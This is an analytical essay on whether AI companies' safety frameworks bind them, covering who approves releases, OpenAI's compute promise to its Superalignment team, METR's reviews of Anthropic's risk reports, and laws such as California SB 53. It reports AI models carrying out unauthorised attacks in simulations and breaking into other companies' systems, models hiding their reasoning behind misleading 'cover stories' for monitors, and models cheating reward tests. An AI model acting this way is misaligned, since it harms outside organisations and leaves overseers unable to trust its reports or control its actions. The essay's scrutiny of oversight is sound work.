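It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI applied the bar. On the day the cancellation became public, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Astra had not tried to attack the surrounding systems in OpenAI's own pre-launch tests, which may explain why it passed. On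 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that a lack of failures in such tests did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's phrase "the bar" doesn't identify a rule. If OpenAI published the alignment results a model needs before release, along with the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could tell whether it had followed an existing standard or set a new one after a bad summer.

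## Who writes the documents and who can overrule them

OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained why the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but under the company's framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on releases. The people who write and talk about safety at AI companies often cannot make the company follow what they wrote. Even if they are all sincere, their document is not a plan unless the people who can enforce it have agreed to it.

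### Company policies, team papers and personal posts

Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy in the company's name. Under the version in effect since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose any changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the company breaks the policy, it therefore can't blame a research team for promising too much.

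Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, is a 145-page paper with 30 named authors, most of them researchers. It proposes to prevent misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, limiting who can use those abilities and guarding the model files. It also proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right aims, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access in case the training fails.

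The paper leaves many research problems open and doesn't commit Google to delaying a model if they remain unsolved. A reader who takes it for Google's plan could be badly disappointed even if no one broke a promise. But at least one co-author had influence at the company. Shane Legg co-founded Google DeepMind and at the time also led its AGI Safety Council, an internal body that reviews the company's precautions.

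Anthropic's risk reports began as something closer to a team paper. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was described as practice for obligations the company might later have under its policy, and four authors and two internal reviewers put their names to it. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. One of the reviewers, Evan Hubinger, said a year later that Anthropic had no plan yet. His statement is compatible with the report's finding, because the report covered models in use in the summer of 2025 and a plan has to deal with much stronger ones.

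Anthropic published the August 2026 risk report under its own name, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve it. The report also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model that was hiding its aims would presumably approve of an assessment that cleared it, so Claude's review is weak evidence that the assessment is correct.

Staff also publish in their own names, as Holden Karnofsky did when he defended the new policy. Hubinger posts on LessWrong as evhub. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. He had written the original for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier, and he thanked 19 people for their comments, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had become Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Hubinger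 is therefore unlikely to have been telling the public one thing and his employer another, but nobody at Anthropic had to act on what he wrote.

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a few of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives. OpenAI's own account shared the letter on X. A company can get some credit for caution this way without agreeing to anything, because the request is addressed to a government.

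A statement in the company's name isn't always its considered view either. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The letter called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back that description, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

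### Who decides, and who chose them

The table compares the decision-making arrangements in OpenAI's 2025 framework, from the passages Coggins and colleagues quote, with those in Anthropic's current policy.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff experts, who draft the risk report and collect comments on it |
| Who decides? | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
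| Who chooses the advisers? | The same person who decides | The policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff" without naming who does the designating |
| What does the board do? | Its Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions and may reverse them | It hears about decisions afterwards, except where its approval is compulsory |

Anthropic's officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, checks that the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. One person can therefore help write a rule, decide what it means and approve the model it applies to. This may be practical in a company that moves quickly, but it also means that when a clause is ambiguous, an official who helped approve the release decides how to interpret it. OpenAI had this problem over GPT-5.3-Codex.

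Anthropic's staff can bypass the officer by complaining anonymously to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The board gets a quarterly summary of complaints, including those the company didn't uphold. The company must also promptly tell the board about any proven breach that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

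As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees would choose their own successors and eventually elect a majority of the company's directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could still change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees don't approve ordinary releases. Anthropic needs their approval, and the board's, only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals are imposing similar risks anyway. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give the risk report its final approval, so they have a good deal of influence over whether the decision rests on that argument.

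OpenAI's board committee has more formal power over a single release. In September 2024 the company said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained an assurance that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. A record of how often the committee has disagreed with the chief executive would be far more informative than either statement.

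In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the dispute had not been about product safety. The episode is still the clearest test of whether a board can overrule the head of a leading AI company, and directors who want to stop a valuable release will remember that the board's formal power was not enough to keep Altman out.

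Google spreads the decision more widely. Its February 2025 framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of bodies that might review and approve the response to a dangerous model. Two senior Google DeepMind managers chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Because the framework listed the councils only as examples, an outsider couldn't tell which of them had to agree or what happened if they disagreed.

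No outside body has to approve changes to the text at any of the three companies. Anthropic's trust comes closest, but the company's board only has to consult it.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

A safety team needs computing power as well as a say in decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team.

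Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share of compute and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

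The promise was loosely worded from the start. If a company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and tripled its total every year, it could keep the promise to the letter by setting aside 20 units, which would be under 7% of the total after one year and a little over 2% after two. But the complaints date from the first ten months, when growth had had less time to shrink the share, so this generous reading is a weak defense of OpenAI.

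This looks more like weak commitment than a promise made in bad faith. A company interested only in publicity would have been less likely to put its chief scientist in charge. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, so the team may have lost its best advocate for reasons that had little to do with safety. Either way, the researchers whose work depended on the promise couldn't enforce it, and a published strategy that relies on a team's future research is unreliable if the team's budget isn't secure.

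### What witnesses stand to gain

Leike had reason to be hard on OpenAI, because within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think its main rival is careless. But under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. Public criticism could therefore be expensive, and the silence of other leavers from that period is hard to interpret. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns about it.

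Testimony under oath should be better evidence, but witnesses answer only what lawyers ask. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. Sutskever and Musk both now run competitors to OpenAI. The deposition is mostly about whether colleagues could trust Altman, and only indirectly about safety procedures.

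Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that Altman told Murati the legal department thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board. Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, who did not back this up. If the account is right, a safety review could depend on whether a subordinate checked what the chief executive had said. The incident happened before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, so it is not evidence that anyone broke that document's rules.

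Current employees have the opposite bias, since many own shares and all have to work with the people they would be criticising, so their statements that hurt the company deserve more weight. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan is an example.

### The employees' fears of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) contains the largest body of recent insider testimony. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than any the companies sell. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

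Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers who knew what a release would involve said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

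One of their technical worries is about monitoring. Companies have long monitored models by having them write out their reasoning step by step, but according to Mills, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. Another worry is that models trained by trial and error get better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards. A safety framework that sorts models by their test results is unreliable if the models can manipulate those results.

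Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed in its reply that employees are frightened. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

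The two dozen sources are anonymous and make up a tiny fraction of the thousands of people who work at the two companies. Reporters are also more likely to hear from worried employees. But Anthropic is newly listed on the stock market and OpenAI is preparing to follow, so the sources had money to lose if the story hurt the share price. There are also too many of them for a single grudge to explain what they said.

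The story gives some support to the companies' documents. If staff think the models are too dangerous to release and the companies haven't released them, the reason could be the frameworks, fear of another Hugging Face incident, or a product that isn't ready. The employees' main complaint is that they don't trust the people who will make the next decision.

Keeping models in-house would also move the danger to where the frameworks are weaker. OpenAI requires its High-level safeguards against misuse to be in place before release, so a model that is never released would avoid them, though it would still be subject to the safeguards for internal use and the rules for the Critical level. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic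 makes that determination itself. Still, if the employees are right about how much stronger these models are, the company should be able either to show that analysis or to explain why it decided that none was due.

### What METR found when it looked inside

Outside reviewers can avoid some of these conflicts of interest if the company lets them see enough. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the part of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced permanent access for evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback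 led to minor changes but didn't change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

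METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter more than the agreement itself. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its precautions would probably prevent a disaster even if some models were misaligned. METR's reviewers relied mostly on the limits of what the models could do, but each new model can do more. Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations, acknowledging that covert abilities could be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

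Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that the company had left out of the public version of the document. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the omissions, since describing a monitoring failure can help someone repeat it. Even so, sceptics expect this kind of difference between internal and public accounts.

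Anthropic's handling of the review counts in its favour. It wrote an internal report frank enough to reveal the weakness, gave it to reviewers likely to notice, and let them publish a conclusion it could have vetoed. A company that wanted only reassurance would not have done all three. The veto is still a problem, because readers who see only the reviews Anthropic allowed can't tell whether it blocked others.

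In its other reviews, METR also tends to accept that the current risk is low while finding fault with the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) said more bluntly that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company that keeps sending its work to a reviewer who criticizes it this way probably wants more than an endorsement.

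METR had much better access for its November assessments, including extensive non-public data beyond the August report. With that access, it found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which it could not have concluded from public documents. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, but anyone relying on those conclusions has to trust METR.

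Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's ban on reviewers with close personal ties to the company covers family, romantic and household ties, but not friendship or a shared office.

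The reviews are the best evidence against the charge that the reviewers are too close to the company, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have called the risk report "far from adequate". The objection that they lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them. METR can publicly disagree with a release, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to go ahead.

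In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements, but METR's reviewers had to give their best guess about whether an argument was persuasive. If Anthropic's leaders had read the same evidence differently, no agreed test would have shown who was wrong.

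## What companies accept when the documents become legally binding

METR can criticise an AI company but can't fine it. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. This gives outsiders a new way to test whether a company means to keep its promises. A company that does loses little if the state can punish it for breaking them, while an insincere one would rather keep them voluntary or word the binding version so loosely that it couldn't break it.

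The test is imperfect because even a sincere company can break a rule by accident and will have lawyers try to limit that risk. Companies also choose which document the law applies to, so that choice is evidence too.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using their models internally. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, so a company may set a very high threshold or promise little once a model crosses it.

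A company may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The fine for any violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

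In the earlier example, a company's safeguard is two months late while a rival prepares to release. If the company's framework requires the safeguard before launch, releasing the model anyway would violate SB 53, but the company can release it legally by deleting the requirement first. On one reading of the 30-day rule, it could even launch under the new text and publish that text afterwards, though it would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day.

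| Law or code | Takes effect | What a company must do with its framework | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish it, follow it, review it every year and justify material changes | The attorney general can sue, but nobody inspects routinely |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish it and follow it | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Independent auditors every year, from 2028 |
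| EU Code of Practice | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Give it to the EU's AI Office and base decisions to proceed on whether the risks are acceptable | The AI Office |

New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

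The European code is formally voluntary. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signers must supply the AI Office with frameworks that meet specified criteria. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signers commit to decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign. It has therefore accepted in Europe something close to the rule it dropped from its RSP seven months later, although signers decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

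A company can take much of a European framework from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, has sample language and placeholders for a company to fill in. Readers can therefore no longer learn much from the fact that a company has a framework, but they can still learn from what it writes in the blanks.

Companies found these laws fairly easy to accept. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

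### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and similar laws, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic said the RSP would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

The two documents differ on chemical and biological weapons, the danger on which Anthropic has done the most work. In the RSP, Anthropic considers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use these weapons. For such models, it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, bug bounties and security measures. Anthropic says that it will publish any changes to the details and that the protection will stay at least as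 strong. It says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

The FCF covers the same danger. Anthropic says it sets out a tiered system for evaluating models and explains the company's approach to safeguards. The Midas Project calls it significantly thinner than the RSP and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If that is right, Anthropic could replace its classifiers with weaker ones and break the RSP without breaking the FCF, so California couldn't fine it for non-compliance.

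The Midas Project concludes that Anthropic responded to the law by trying to minimise its commitments. It argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had complied with the FCF, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with.

The FCF covers a wider range of dangers than the RSP, though, including cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic removed from the RSP in February 2026. SB 53 counts these among catastrophic risks, so the company can't drop them from its legal document as easily. California's definition of catastrophic risk also starts at a smaller scale, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in the RSP for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. This difference is an innocent reason to have two documents, but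 it doesn't explain why the legal one has weaker safeguards against biological weapons.

Scientific uncertainty doesn't explain the difference either, because the same company wrote both documents with the same knowledge of how well its classifiers worked. At the time, the RSP still listed what Anthropic called "Required Safeguards" for each capability threshold, so the company had suitable language to copy. The most likely explanation is that only one of the documents could lead to fines.

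That still leaves open whether the motive was evasion or caution. SB 53's good-faith exemption applies only to statements, not to a company's failure to comply with its framework, although the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is. A company that promises strong filters and mistakenly runs a weaker version for a week has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate" filters may not have broken its own even if it runs the weaker version all year. This makes ambitious promises riskier, so a sincere company would have reason to keep its best ones out of the binding text.

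The fines are too small to make this a complete excuse. Suppose Anthropic had copied ten precise promises into the FCF, and each had a 5% chance of an accidental breach in any year. Even if every breach drew the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $500,000 a year. The company may have feared something else, such as investors or customers using an official finding against it in other lawsuits, or its lawyers may have cut the promises out of habit.

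A company already planning to drop its pause commitment would have had a more specific reason to keep the RSP away from the regulator. Drafts of version 3.0 from December 2025 would show whether Anthropic was planning this. Keeping the RSP separate meant that the state couldn't have fined Anthropic for breaking the pause commitment before the company dropped it. It gained Anthropic little secrecy, because the company published the new text and its reasons the day it dropped the commitment, well within California's deadline.

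Anthropic can lawfully break a voluntary promise in its RSP, but lying about having kept it would be illegal. If the company weakened its classifiers and went on telling people they were as strong as ever, the attorney general could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements isn't limited to the compliance framework, so it could apply to an RSP, a system card or a remark to a journalist.

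Anthropic had itself proposed part of this, asking that it be illegal for a company to lie about complying with its own framework. It argued that enforcement could then focus on purposeful misconduct. This counts modestly in Anthropic's favour, because a company that expected to lie would have been unwise to propose such a law.

### Promises, puffery and lies

Courts have long distinguished promises people are entitled to rely on from puffery, meaning boasts too vague for anyone sensible to take literally. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal heard a case against a company that had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and asked for the money. The company said the offer was a mere puff, but the judges disagreed, partly because the advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to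 show its sincerity.

Courts often reject shareholder claims based on corporate codes of conduct. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of an ethics code he had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected the claim, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't imply that everyone at the company always follows it.

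An AI safety framework can contain both testable promises and vague ones. Anthropic's promise of filters at least as robust as its first classifiers is specific enough to test, but its promise to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry would be very hard to prove false. Anthropic's claim to City AM that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards falls in between, because someone could compare the safeguards but would first have to decide what "strongest" meant.

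The distinction gives lawyers a simple way to reduce legal risk without anyone changing their mind about safety. They can replace "will" with "aim to", replace a number with an adjective, or describe what the company does now instead of promising to continue it.

SB 53 slightly limits a company's ability to write only aspirations. The company has to describe its approach to all ten subjects, so a framework containing only aspirations might not comply, although "describe" is a low standard.

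The law also changes what a critic has to prove. To win a fraud case over a broken promise, a plaintiff generally has to show that the speaker never meant to keep it, and a later change of mind is not fraud. Under SB 53, the attorney general needs to show only that the company didn't comply. That is easier to prove, but a penalty for non-compliance wouldn't show whether the company had been insincere. A penalty for a false statement would be much stronger evidence of insincerity, because the law exempts honest and reasonable mistakes.

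### Enforcement so far

California had to decide early in SB 53's first year how to respond to The Midas Project's complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The Hugging Face attack was the first large case, and it exposed a gap in the Act. OpenAI's models had broken into another company during a security test without hurting anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules. The Act's definitions help explain why. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to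 get around its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for attacks that could expose other organisations' confidential information. It is mildly reassuring that the rule would have applied to OpenAI's own worst incident. But it would also have bound OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it wasn't clear that lawmakers could act in time.

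State officials used other powers. In August, several states sent OpenAI a letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), criticising the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was in fact isolated. California also opened a formal investigation and followed it with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the federal consumer regulator was also escalating a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

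California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state used older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which suited the facts better than SB 53. Those laws also let a court order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued OpenAI, under that state's law against deceptive and unfair practices.

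On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They are using California's unfair business practices law to try to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

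California accuses OpenAI of overstating its safety, while Public Citizen takes AI company leaders' warnings about danger at face value. Both could be right, but the second approach gives chief executives a reason to stop issuing warnings. If it succeeds, lawyers will tell companies to remove candid estimates of danger from essays and risk reports, and outsiders will lose some of their best evidence of what the leaders believe. Even an unsuccessful suit may have some of this effect.

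### How the fines compare with revenue

In December 2026 Fortune put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. At that rate, the company needs ten and a half minutes to bring in enough revenue to cover California's maximum fine for one violation. The Midas Project made a similar point in the spring, when Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 26 minutes.

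A company could be fined for each violation, but the Act doesn't define how to count violations. A state might treat one release as a single violation or count each missing safeguard separately. Either way, the fines would have little effect on a company's decision about whether to delay an important model for two months.

Europe's penalties are much larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the AI Act's maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover. On revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine. OpenAI's maximum would be lower for now, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and the company has been growing quickly.

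California's older consumer laws can also lead to larger penalties than SB 53, even though the maximum is $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, with a very large number of communications counted as separate violations. An AI company that repeated a false safety claim in thousands of places might therefore face larger penalties under the consumer laws than under SB 53, which was written for AI companies.

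SB 53 could change behaviour more through its whistleblower protections than through its fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But the Act bars a developer from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the attorney general that it has broken the Act. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. In the numerical model of a pledge to pause, these protections raise the chance of being caught, which matters more than adding a $1 million fine to a $300 million loss.

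### Whether liability makes documents vaguer or truer

Some evidence supports the worry about vagueness. Anthropic's binding document is less detailed than its voluntary one on biological weapons. OpenAI's binding framework is full of phrases like "as appropriate," and was designated three months after a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking a more specific one. This evidence covers only two companies, though they usually take the top two places in rankings of safety frameworks.

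Other disclosure laws create a similar incentive. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines rules that require developers to describe their training data. It argues that some developers may rationally refuse, because the penalty for refusing is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability they could face if they disclosed. An AI company may likewise find it cheaper to defend a vague framework than to explain in court why it broke a precise one.

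The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Legal duties seem to have led companies to cover more subjects but not to promise much more about each.

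Liability should affect reports of fact differently from promises. A company can avoid liability for a promise by not making it, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and any outside involvement whenever it releases a new frontier model. It may redact sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted originals for five years. A company that invents a test result therefore risks an investigator finding the real one later. In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had fallen short. The law's ban on false statements may have encouraged the admission, though OpenAI had also been candid in earlier system cards.

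Making safety documents legally binding probably makes their promises vaguer and their factual statements more accurate. This is a reasonable tradeoff for outsiders trying to judge a company's sincerity, because they learn more from an accurate account of what it did than from its stated intentions. But it will disappoint anyone who wanted the law to hold companies to demanding safeguards.

The Midas Project proposes that companies no longer write the rules they must follow. It cites American accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. It also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that technologists should take the lead because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He considers SB 53's flexibility arguably a strength. Ball may be right about the technical details, but standards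 can be flexible without each company choosing its own. As long as companies choose their own standards, larger fines will also give them more reason to promise less.

Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will show how much this matters, because an auditor can check a company's compliance only with what it has written. Anthropic could make those audits more informative by copying its promise about biological-weapons filters from the RSP into the FCF. It says it will keep that promise whatever its competitors do, so being held to it should be very little burden.
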